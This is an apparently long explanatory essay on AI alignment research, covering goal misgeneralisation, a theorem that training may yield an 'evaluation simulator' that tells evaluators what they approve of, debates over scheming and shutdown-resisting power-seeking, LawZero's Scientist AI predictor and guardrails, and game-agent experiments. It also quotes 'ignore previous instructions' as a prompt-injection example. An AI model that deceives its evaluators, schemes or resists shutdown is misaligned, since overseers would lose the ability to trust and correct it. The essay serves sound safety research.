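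Alexander says the problem is no worse for Musk's company than for any other, but that two features of the plan might make it harder to solve. First, developers can practise getting AI to follow orders on today's commercial products, but a maximally curious AI would have little use in an office, so they would get less practice before the stakes were high. Second, and more speculatively, Alexander suspects that the goals closest to benign curiosity are unusually bad, such as wanting to vivisect people.

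In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that training an AI to seek truth doesn't reliably make it care about truth. They explain the general problem in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, using the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. The AI might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner, and most likely has some mixture of such preferences. Similarly, an AI that gives true answers might want to give true answers, or it might have the nearest alternative goal, which is the approval of the person checking them.

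### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues formalised this last case as a theorem in June 2026. They study *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training a capable AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. They define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable.

The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. The developers can check its answers about temperature against the measurements. But sunshine is *latent*, or hidden from the developers, because nobody has measured it, so they can reward answers about it only by using their own best guess.

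To see how the theorem works, suppose the developers guess from temperature and rainfall alone, and call any warm, dry day sunny. All the training reports come from a mild country where this guess is always right. Later the AI receives reports from a hot country with dust storms. It learned about dust storms in its earlier training on text, and can recognise one from the wind speed.

| Weather report | Is the sun shining? | Developers' guess | Honest reporter | Reporter that copies the guess |
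|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: warm, dry, light wind | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: cold, wet, light wind | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| Later: hot, dry, gale | No | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of reporter an *evaluation simulator*, because it gives whatever answer the evaluator would mark as correct. The two reporters answer identically throughout training.

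The formal version uses two utility functions. U gives 1 point for the answer most likely to be true given the AI's information, and Ũ gives 1 point for the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict. The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between U and Ũ if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are best for both. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, in at least one possible situation, every policy that is best for Ũ scores very badly on U. In the example, the mild country makes the environment ambiguous and the dust storm makes the two functions diverge.

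A training strategy is *indifferent* between two models if, for all the developers know, it might produce either of them.

In the theorem, the reward is the evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some other situation. A training strategy that is indifferent between all the models that perform optimally in training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

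The proof considers a model that does whatever is best for Ũ in every possible situation. Because the environment is ambiguous, this model is also optimal for U throughout training, so an indifferent strategy might produce it. But Ũ substantially diverges from U, so there is a situation outside training in which the model does very badly by the intended standard. A more general lemma in the paper applies the same reasoning to any pair of goals and does not involve honesty.

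### Why perfect feedback doesn't help

In the weather example, every reward in training is correct. But a correct reward can distinguish two models only if they give different answers, and these two always give the same answers in the mild country. Training on more reports from that country would therefore not help to distinguish them.

Adding reports from the hot country would make things worse. On the day of the dust storm, the developers would mark "yes" as correct, so the honest reporter would lose a point and the simulator would gain one. Friedl and colleagues prove in a second theorem that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful, because a model can't exploit them and may still do best by being honest.

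As long as the developers depend on their own guess, they therefore can't distinguish the two reporters when it is right, and they reward the dishonest one when it is predictably wrong. They could make this fact observable by installing a sunshine recorder. But the theorem still applies if the evaluator would be wrong in even one remaining situation, and Friedl and colleagues think it unlikely that developers will ever be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

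Economists know ways to reward honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. This works because the bidder already has a fixed goal and the auctioneer actually hands over the item. A chatbot answering a customer usually gets no reward for that answer, so its honesty depends on training having left it with a lasting tendency to be honest. The theorem concerns whether feedback can guarantee that tendency.

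### "May" is weaker than "will"

The theorem shows that training *may* produce a dishonest model, but not how likely this is. It would be true whether this happened once in a thousand attempts or almost every time.

According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on a model's behaviour produces an honest model with certainty. The theorem is narrower. It covers only strategies that are indifferent between the candidates, and a strategy could depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. For example, if developers knew that a certain kind of network always learned to report its beliefs, the theorem would not apply to that network. The definition also includes the phrase "for all the developers know", so the result is partly about developers' ignorance. It shows that they can't be sure of getting an honest model if they have no grounds for ruling out a dishonest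 one.

The theorem is still useful, because many people would expect perfect feedback to be enough. It also shows that developers would need either some knowledge of which goals training favours or evidence other than behaviour, such as measurements from inside the network. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such evidence as a topic for future research. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, answers the theorem with an argument that depends on how the predictor learns.

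It is unclear which weather reporter training would favour. Both have to understand the weather. The honest one can then state its conclusion, while the simulator must also work out what the developers would think, which seems like extra work. But a language model has been trained on a lot of human opinion, so predicting what a person would say may be the easier task for it. The answer could differ between networks. Experiments on game-playing agents have begun to measure which goals training favours, though the goals are much simpler.

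The choice of objective still matters, because it affects which behaviour earns reward and therefore which goals remain candidates. A model rewarded for clicks could learn many goals, but probably not truthfulness about unpopular facts, since that would get it fewer clicks. Rewarding accurate predictions at least leaves truthfulness as a candidate. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a related design, in which developers train a model only to predict the base objective and attach it to a fixed planning program. Training then favours correct predictions even where a wrong one would have led to a good action. They think this avoids some of the problem, although the data still don't determine what the model will predict in unfamiliar situations.

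### Can possible goals be counted?

Some researchers argue that a model will probably learn a wrong goal, not just that it may, because many goals fit the training data and only a few of those are intended.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, criticised a version of this argument that concerns *scheming*, in which an AI secretly plans to gain power while pretending to share its developers' aims. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had argued that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal. By this argument, there are more possible goals for schemers than for non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

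Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right, whatever sums they give for the other pairs, has more than 430 million digits, and almost none of those functions can add. Yet networks do learn to solve addition problems they haven't seen.

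Training could also reach solutions that generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on everything else. They found many such networks, often close to the good ones in parameter space, but ordinary training avoided them and produced a network that was 98.5 per cent accurate on new data. Gradient descent evidently doesn't pick at random from all the functions that fit the training data.

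Different ways of counting also give different answers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line drawn from one point on the circle to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. A "random" goal likewise has no definite meaning until someone says how the goal is chosen.

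Several defenders of the argument replied in the discussions under both essays that one should weight the possibilities by how likely training is to produce them, with simpler ones getting more weight. With this weighting, the argument correctly predicts that networks will learn addition, because addition is much simpler than a table of 100 million arbitrary answers. The defenders maintain that most of the weight still falls on goals that people would not want.

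That is a better argument, but its conclusion now depends mostly on how the goals are weighted rather than how many there are. One critic in the discussion pointed out that Langosco and colleagues largely fixed their coin agent by moving the coin in a few per cent of training levels. Countless strange goals still fitted the new data, but the agent learned the intended one. A defender could reply that "get the coin" is an unusually simple goal. "Tell people the truth as you understand it, even when they can't check" may or may not be simple for a neural network, and nobody knows how to calculate the weight each goal should get.

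*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts that counting provides some evidence, but argues that it deserves less weight the further it is from how training works. The discussion compares counting to listing every possible set of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of those creatures would have legs, yet evolution has produced legs in plenty of intelligent animals. We need to find out whether training has a similar tendency to produce harmless goals.

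Belrose and Pope raise the more radical objection that an AI has no true goal underneath its behaviour. They compare the safety debate to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where frogs live, the dots are nearly always flies, and Belrose and Pope think there is no further fact about what the frog "really" wants. In their view, training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

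This is a problem for theories that depend on an explicit objective inside the network, as Hubinger's does. It weakens the general argument less, because the learned goal can be defined by behaviour, as Shah's team does. For example, we can observe whether a frog in a laboratory full of black pellets snaps at them without knowing whether it has an explicit objective. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that we don't yet know which patterns of behaviour will dominate in unfamiliar situations, which are the situations where goal misgeneralisation occurs. Their conclusion that spontaneous scheming has a probability of perhaps 0.1 per cent or less therefore doesn't apply to goal misgeneralisation, which requires no secret plan.

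### Are the known cases too mild to matter?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that learning a wrong goal is far from enough to make a model cause a catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would technically be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to take over the world. A takeover would require values that were wrong by an enormous amount. The AI would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that it would accept that loss.

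It is also not enough to show that power would be useful to the AI. Thorstad says that money would help with many personal goals, but that this is no reason to rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

Thorstad finds that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the necessary degree of error. In one, a game-playing agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. In another, an agent that had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful cut them down too fast somewhere else. These were simple systems, and Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as AI grows more capable and trains on a wider range of situations. Any current language model can explain why collecting keys without opening chests is a mistake in that game.

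Thorstad also tried an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent AI looks for a cure for cancer by giving everyone tumours and testing drugs on them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, refused when asked whether it would do this, and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because both a model that cared about people and one that had learned to say what its evaluators approve of would say no. People can easily judge the answer, so the question can't distinguish the two models, just as the mild country couldn't distinguish the weather reporters. Thorstad is right that the model understands the moral point, but that understanding may not control what the model does. An AI could know that its developers would disapprove of a plan and still carry it out.

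Wider training has a similar limitation. It should remove many mistakes like the coin and key ones, because developers can see them and add examples that correct them. It helps less where people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and more capable systems will probably work on more such questions. So misgeneralisation might well become rarer overall but persist where it is hardest to notice.

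Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that the good behaviour of current systems is little evidence that much more intelligent ones will behave well. They compare this to human reproduction. Early humans had children, as evolution had "trained" them to, but most people weren't interested when sperm and egg banks offered them the chance to have hundreds of offspring. What people wanted had always differed from what evolution selected for, and technology made the difference visible. A weak AI with badly wrong values might likewise only hoard keys because it lacks the ability to do more harm.

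This reply explains why mild cases are compatible with serious danger, but it isn't evidence of danger. If bad behaviour confirms the theory and good behaviour counts for almost nothing, it is hard to see what a developer could observe that would count against the theory, so Thorstad's request for a stronger argument is reasonable.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among the possible outcomes, an ideal agent does best by keeping its options open, which usually means not letting anyone shut it down. Thorstad objects that this is another counting argument. A person who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the number of crimes available doesn't make any of them more likely. That depends on how the person came to have their values, and Turner's model leaves out training.

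Thorstad also shows that the count is easy to manipulate by replacing the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. Dreamland then offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most ways of shuffling the rewards favour going there. If that is a poor reason to expect an AI to go to Dreamland, the original count is also a poor reason to expect it to resist being shut down.

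Thorstad's claim about the known cases is somewhat out of date. The agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation were not simple systems, and what they did was much more serious than hoarding keys, though still far less serious than disempowering humanity. Their behaviour may not have been goal misgeneralisation, however, because the fault may have been in what the evaluation rewarded.

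## Theory: predictors that are never rewarded for what their answers cause

Yoshua Bengio hopes to avoid wrong goals by building an AI that has no goals. In February 2025, he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to the agents that leading AI companies were developing. In their design, a world model would produce theories to explain data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help human scientists, check the actions of untrusted AI agents, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

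The 2025 paper contained no equations. In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, defined the central component mathematically and proved a theorem about its safety.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes as its model the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall but have no preference about where it lands. The paper treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the range of actions available, and it aims for a system with a great deal of intelligence and very little of the other two. If two theories explained all past observations equally well, a knowledge-seeking agent would look for an experiment to decide between them, whereas Scientist AI would average over both without seeking evidence to decide between them.

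### Recording who said what

Ordinary language models learn by imitating human text. People write to persuade or deceive others, or to protect themselves, so a model may pick up those habits, along with false claims that people often repeat.

LawZero's remedy is *contextualisation*, which turns every text into a statement that is certainly true. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote this. The training data would record "someone claimed X" instead of "X", along with who made the claim, where and when. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a *communication act*. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true statement when it is recorded as something a particular speaker said. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would go into the data as plain facts. Claims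 in scientific papers would normally count as communication acts.

The truth of X then becomes a *latent variable*, something the system can't observe and has to infer. Whenever the data record that someone claimed X, the system must give a probability to "X is true" as a possible explanation for the claim. It can also consider others, such as that the person was mistaken or had a reason to lie.

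An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose a new drug has a 20 per cent chance of working. Its manufacturer announces that it works, which the manufacturer would do 95 per cent of the time if it did and 80 per cent of the time if it didn't. After the announcement, the probability that the drug works is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.23.

The manufacturer's announcement makes little difference to the probability that the drug works, because the manufacturer would probably have made it whether or not the drug worked. Then an independent laboratory reports that the drug works. It would report this 80 per cent of the time if the drug worked and 5 per cent of the time if it didn't, so the probability rises to about 83 per cent. A thousand websites copying the manufacturer's announcement would hardly change that probability, but they might well change the answer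 of a model that had learned to imitate websites.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, and its result is a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability of a statement after taking the evidence into account. Scientist AI would aim to do the same for every question anyone could put to it in words. If P₀ is the probability before seeing any data, and D is the whole dataset, the ideal answer to question y in context x is

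P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D).

P₀ gives more weight to theories with shorter descriptions. Ring and Orseau's idealised agents also weighted every possible world by its plausibility, but they then chose actions, whereas the posterior only gives probabilities.

No computer could calculate this posterior exactly, so LawZero plans to train a neural network, Q, to approximate it. The training objective must be zero when Q gives the ideal answer to every question, and greater than zero otherwise. For difficult questions, a component called the Explainer generates statements that might be relevant, and Q estimates how probable each one is. The system averages over several such explanations, which people can inspect along with the answer.

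Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualisation but give no algorithm for it. Any method will sometimes sort statements wrongly. They propose marking anything doubtful as a communication act, which is cautious but leaves few plain facts about subjects such as history and psychology. In those subjects, the system would have to learn what "X is true" means largely from what people have said about X.

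### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system that only makes predictions can still change the world, because people act on what it predicts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who wants to predict the result correctly. The player could do so by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecasting error, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who can't affect the event gets the best expected score by giving an honest probability.

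Now imagine that a widely trusted AI forecasts whether a bank will collapse. If it announces 40 per cent, some customers take their money out, and this makes the chance of collapse exactly 40 per cent. If it announces 98 per cent, there is a panic and the chance becomes 98 per cent. The expected scores are:

- Announcing 40 per cent: 0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24
- Announcing 98 per cent: 0.98 × (1 − 0.98)² + 0.02 × (0 − 0.98)² ≈ 0.02

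Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so an honesty rule gives no reason to prefer either. But if the developers keep whichever version of the AI proves most accurate after release, they will tend to keep the one that announces 98 per cent and ruins the bank. The harm doesn't affect the score, and an announcement of 2 per cent would score equally well if it calmed customers enough to make itself true. Selecting for accuracy therefore favours whichever outcome is easiest to predict, good or bad. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent had the same incentive when it used the delusion box to produce a constant signal.

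*Consequence-invariant training* removes this pressure by never using the effects of a network's deployed answers to adjust or select the network. The network learns from a fixed set of records. A bank that failed in 2008 failed regardless of what the network now predicts about it, so the network can improve its score only by predicting better. Developers also must not choose between saved versions of the network based on how their forecasts turned out. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, adds that training must not reward *expected* future accuracy either. Otherwise, a network that could foresee the effects of its forecasts might bias them to reduce its later errors.

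The predictor still has to account for the effects of forecasts, or it will get cases like the bank wrong. Developers would therefore ask it conditional questions, such as "If the system announced 40 per cent, how likely would the bank be to collapse?" The answer is 40 per cent. If the announcement were 98 per cent, the answer would be 98 per cent, so either forecast would be accurate if announced. A choice between them is still needed, but a separate program, called the *scaffold*, makes it using written rules that people can check, such as a preference for the less harmful outcome. The choice therefore no longer depends on a tendency hidden inside the network.

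Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting the predictor to answer such conditional questions accurately remains an open problem. Historical data contain few cases in which a powerful AI announced a forecast and people reacted to it. Bengio's team suggests creating small artificial cases and adding the results to the data.

Bengio and colleagues allow the observed effects of a predictor's answers to go into a later predictor's dataset as ordinary records. That seems reasonable, since a forecaster should learn from recent history. But if a company dropped designs between training runs because their forecasts had turned out badly, it would again be selecting for consequences, though more slowly.

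The formal definition of consequence-invariance is based on symmetry. Suppose a number moves left or right along a line at random, and the predictor's announcements can influence which way it goes. If left and right were equally likely to begin with, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them as mirror images. It can't steer the number towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −10. But it could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry rules out only some kinds of steering, and Bengio and colleagues have not worked out how much protection it would give in realistic cases.

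### Withholding risky answers

An honest answer can be dangerous, so the scaffold checks it with a *guardrail* before releasing it. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates the chance at 55 per cent. Before releasing this figure, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how likely a harmful outcome would be if the user received it, and how likely if the user received nothing. If releasing the figure would bring a 30 per cent chance of serious harm, the system withholds it.

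The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by more than a fixed factor. The odds are the probability that harm happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raising the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts about the same as raising it from one in 1,000 to one in 100, because both multiply the odds by about ten.

The designers can describe the harm in ordinary language. Bengio told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that nobody can write a mathematical formula for harm to people or societies. If a description of harm has several possible meanings, the predictor should become less certain, and the system will then probably reject the request.

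But checking answers one at a time may not be enough. A chemist could split the question about the toxin into twenty innocent-looking ones that each add little risk. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could together have an unacceptable effect. They assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk low if it used the ideal posterior, and say that developers would have to check this for each use. They also assume that giving no answer is safe, which might not be true in a medical emergency.

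The guardrail also relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. If the predictor consistently underestimates the danger of its answers, the guardrail will let them through. The safety theorem is about how likely this is.

### The safety bound

The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a *dangerous predictor*. A predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, it would raise the probability of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount compared with a system that never answers.

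To follow the theorem, imagine all the networks that random initialisation could produce, before any training. Sort them into narrow bands, so that the networks in each band have almost the same score on the training objective. The theorem uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any of these bands before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply that fraction. If C_bad is 1,000, the dangerous fraction of a band after training is at most 1,000 times what it was before.

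At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The dangerous fraction across all the bands together is at most C_bad × R_shell, because it is at most that in each band.

The theorem's limit on the probability of getting a dangerous predictor depends heavily on C_bad. Suppose, using invented figures, that R_shell is one in a billion. If C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 100 million, it is at most one in ten. If C_bad is a billion or more, the limit is at least 1, so the theorem gives no protection.

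Bengio argues that R_shell should be extremely small, because causing a disaster on purpose takes many coordinated steps. In the 2025 talk, he compared this to winning a game of Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game lasts 100 moves, a player choosing at random has a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of winning. The 2026 paper uses the example of a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 would make each error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

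The errors would probably not be independent, though. A network that had wrongly learned that flattery never harms anyone could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also accept that dangerous predictors would be less rare if the necessary errors occurred together in many networks.

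Bengio's remark to 80,000 Hours that not much evil can come from a randomly initialised network is also less reassuring than it sounds, because R_shell has to be small in every band, including those with excellent scores. Most random networks produce nonsense, and hardly any fall into these bands. The few that do are very good predictors by chance, and the incompetence of the rest tells us little about how many of these few are dangerous. The paper states that it needs R_shell to be small even in these bands, and supports this stronger claim with the argument about coordination.

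Researchers could test the claim by training many networks and searching those with similar scores for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a small value of R_shell, but finding none would not confirm it, because nobody could check enough networks to detect a danger of one in a billion.

The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't depend on C_bad. With unlimited computing power, the predictor would approach the ideal posterior, and it would be safe if the ideal guardrail was safe. This is why Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that Scientist AI should become safer with more computing power. The 2026 theorem is an attempt to cover real networks, which will all fall short of the ideal.

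### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem is about one danger, that the predictor itself turns out to be harmful. Besides misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on the predictor, Bengio and colleagues leave out several other dangers:

- The data might not reveal a hazard. The theorem judges danger by the ideal posterior and not by what would really happen, so it gives no protection in that case.
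- Attackers could hide commands in text that the system reads, which is known as *prompt injection*. The words "ignore previous instructions" should have little effect, because contextualisation would record them as something somebody wrote. But the paper offers this only as a reason for optimism.
- Developers could let several predictors interact.
- Someone could choose the data or the starting assumptions so that even the ideal posterior led to harm.

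As of November 2026, LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a trained Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety paper, mentions proposed experiments but no findings. LawZero's research page includes one experimental paper, on whether existing language models could detect artificial disturbances to their own internal activity. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

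Bengio thinks the theorem probably won't apply to early versions of those products, because they won't satisfy all its conditions, but that they will still be useful as guardrails. For example, the full design starts from a randomly initialised network. A cheaper experiment would start from an existing language model and train it further on contextualised data, but that model would already have learned to imitate people.

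### Could a goal arise inside the predictor?

A predictor might acquire a goal even if nobody rewards it for having one. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about learned objectives applies to any network that finds its answers by searching, and searching for good explanations is a large part of what Scientist AI is supposed to do.

Suppose a network learned to search for whichever answer would turn out to be accurate. On historical data, it would give the same answers as honest prediction, because its answers could not change what had already happened. After deployment, it could begin to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. This would be goal misgeneralisation, even though the system was supposed to have no goal. Consequence-invariant training would never have rewarded this behaviour, but testing the network on questions about the past would never have revealed it either.

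Bengio and colleagues reply that training would also include questions about the effects of releasing answers, with a guaranteed share for questions about harm. To get a harmful forecast past the guardrail, the network would have to answer many of those questions wrongly, and each wrong answer would worsen its score. It would also have to do this without any memory of earlier questions and without the Explainer revealing what it was doing. Their argument doesn't depend on whether the errors come from a hidden goal or an ordinary fault, because the theorem counts every predictor that produces the dangerous pattern.

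This is a good reply to the idea that the network would face no penalty for having a hidden goal, but it is less convincing as a guarantee. Training can't compare an answer about a future disaster with what happened, so it has to check whether the answer is consistent with what the network has inferred from the past. The lack of memory may not prevent coordination either, since the same network answers every question and could have the same bias each time. In an online discussion of the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, one critic similarly objected that asking conditional questions stops working if the system's answers are coordinated.

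The main dispute is therefore about C_bad. The theorem requires some finite limit on how much training multiplies the dangerous fraction, but it doesn't show that the limit is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be small because nothing in the objective directly rewards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only through an accidental connection with something it does reward. Critics who expect goals to arise inside networks expect such a connection. They think searching for ways to reach an outcome is a generally useful skill, which training may strengthen because it helps with prediction.

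This is also a kind of counting argument. Bengio's team argues that most possible predictors are harmless, much as safety researchers in the debate over scheming argued that most possible goals are bad. Both arguments have the same weakness, because their conclusions depend on how training selects from the possibilities. Belrose and Pope's addition example shows that training can select an extremely rare kind of solution from those with equal scores. But we can't use it to estimate how large C_bad would be, because random networks may already favour simple rules such as addition.

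Bengio's side can reasonably reply that addition is a simple rule that explains all the data, whereas "predict honestly except when it would prevent this particular disaster" is more complicated than honest prediction and fits the data worse. That makes a large C_bad less likely for a predictor with a specific harmful plan. It is less clear that it does so for one with a simple general tendency, such as preferring forecasts that come true.

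A defender of the proposal in the online discussion made a more modest argument that doesn't depend on the theorem, comparing two extreme cases. One AI is trained for years to raise a company's share price, taking many actions a second and learning from the results. The other is scored immediately on each answer, whatever the answer causes. The defender argued that the first is almost certain to become a powerful agent if it becomes competent at all, while the second seems much less likely to. The critic agreed that such measures make agency less likely, but expected them to fail against a system with superhuman abilities.

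Another participant pointed out a possible drawback. If agency is useful for solving problems, a system trained without it may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and the extra computing power might make hidden agency more likely. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Can the predictor's words change their meaning?

Friedl and colleagues have an impossibility theorem showing that correct feedback may still produce a model that copies its evaluator. They say the theorem also covers non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

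LawZero's design differs from the weather reporter in two ways. It doesn't depend on a person marking each answer right or wrong, and its objective must have only one perfect solution, so two predictors that disagree on even one question can't both get a perfect score. With such an objective, honest and dishonest models could not tie, and the theorem would not apply.

But this moves the problem to the objective. Nobody can observe whether most claims are true, so in practice training can only favour probabilities for "X is true" that help to explain what people have said and what instruments have measured. The network might use "the sun is shining" to mean either that the sun is shining or that people would say so.

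Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the ordinary meaning because it explains more. Sunshine affects solar panels, crops and temperatures as well as weather reports, so a single fact can account for many different observations. In the earlier dust storm example, output records from local solar panels could reveal the difference even if every observer was wrong. This advantage over training on human verdicts alone is weaker where human opinion is nearly all the evidence, as with questions about people's private motives.

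Bengio doesn't claim to have solved the problem completely. In the 2025 talk, he argued that an ideally trained system might output "unknown" even when it had learned the answer, but its confident answers would be reliable. This might be enough for a guardrail, which can refuse anything it doesn't confidently classify as safe. The 2026 paper includes a proof that confident errors become rare if the network approaches the ideal posterior on the questions people ask. That condition would not hold for questions containing words whose meanings the network had learned incorrectly.

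When someone at the talk asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He could not completely rule it out, though he thought researchers could design tests for it. The 2026 paper suggests checking whether the predictor gives consistent answers when researchers paraphrase or translate a question. It also acknowledges that the network could have beliefs it can't express in words, which the Explainer would not reveal.

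### When a rater of chess moves becomes a player

The 2025 paper contrasted a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier that only learns to fit its observations. The critic in the online discussion replied that one could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If someone always plays the highest-rated move, the classifier is playing chess, even though nothing inside it has changed.

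The defender answered that acting on a system's answers doesn't by itself make the system choose its outputs to bring about a result even when people try to prevent it, which is the dangerous feature of an agent. Suppose you want to lose a game of chess, so you play whichever move gets the lowest rating. An honest rater gives the same ratings it would have given anyway, and you lose, but an agent that wanted you to win and knew your plan would give the best move the lowest rating.

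That is a good test of whether the rater has a goal of its own, but passing it doesn't make the combination of rater and player harmless. Another participant pointed out that many people will want to use a predictor in the most obvious way, by asking it what code to put in a robot and then putting that code in. The 2026 paper accepts that a system can be an agent even if the predictor inside it is not.

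Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, which one can recover from its behaviour. The theorem doesn't prove the converse, that a system that understands the world must have goals, so it doesn't establish that understanding and agency are inseparable. It also doesn't show that such a system would be free of goals.

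Bengio now intends to turn the predictor into an agent. He told 80,000 Hours that companies want agents, and that one can turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal without violating a safety rule, then choosing an action based on its answers. The goal would be written in words people could read, so training would be less likely to install a different one. A badly chosen goal would still be dangerous, as with any agent.

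A program that searches thousands of plans for the one with the highest estimated success and an acceptable estimated risk will also tend to find plans whose risk the predictor has underestimated. Bengio compares this problem to the way people find prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training. He proposes using the same network to choose actions and to judge their risk, and training it to avoid plans where its risk estimates are uncertain. He says the same kind of mathematics can provide guarantees for this agent, but the 2026 theorem covers only the predictor.

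## Experiments on game-playing agents trained for rewards or curiosity

Theory does not settle which of the possible goals an agent tends to learn in training. Researchers can measure this in small game-playing agents because they control everything the agents see and every reward the agents receive.

### Coins, cheese and keys

The coin agent that ran to the end of the level came from the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation in trained agents. Langosco and colleagues adapted Procgen for these experiments. Procgen is a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen.

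The researchers also trained agents on mixtures of levels, some with the coin at the end and others with it in a random place. Moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so they hadn't learned to ignore it completely.

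In another game, researchers trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained mice with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and made the region larger step by step. The mice continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. So an agent can still rely on a proxy after training in which the proxy was often slightly wrong.

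In a third experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, neither of which was obviously correct. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines and a success if they wanted it to seek yellow things, but the training reward was the same in either case.

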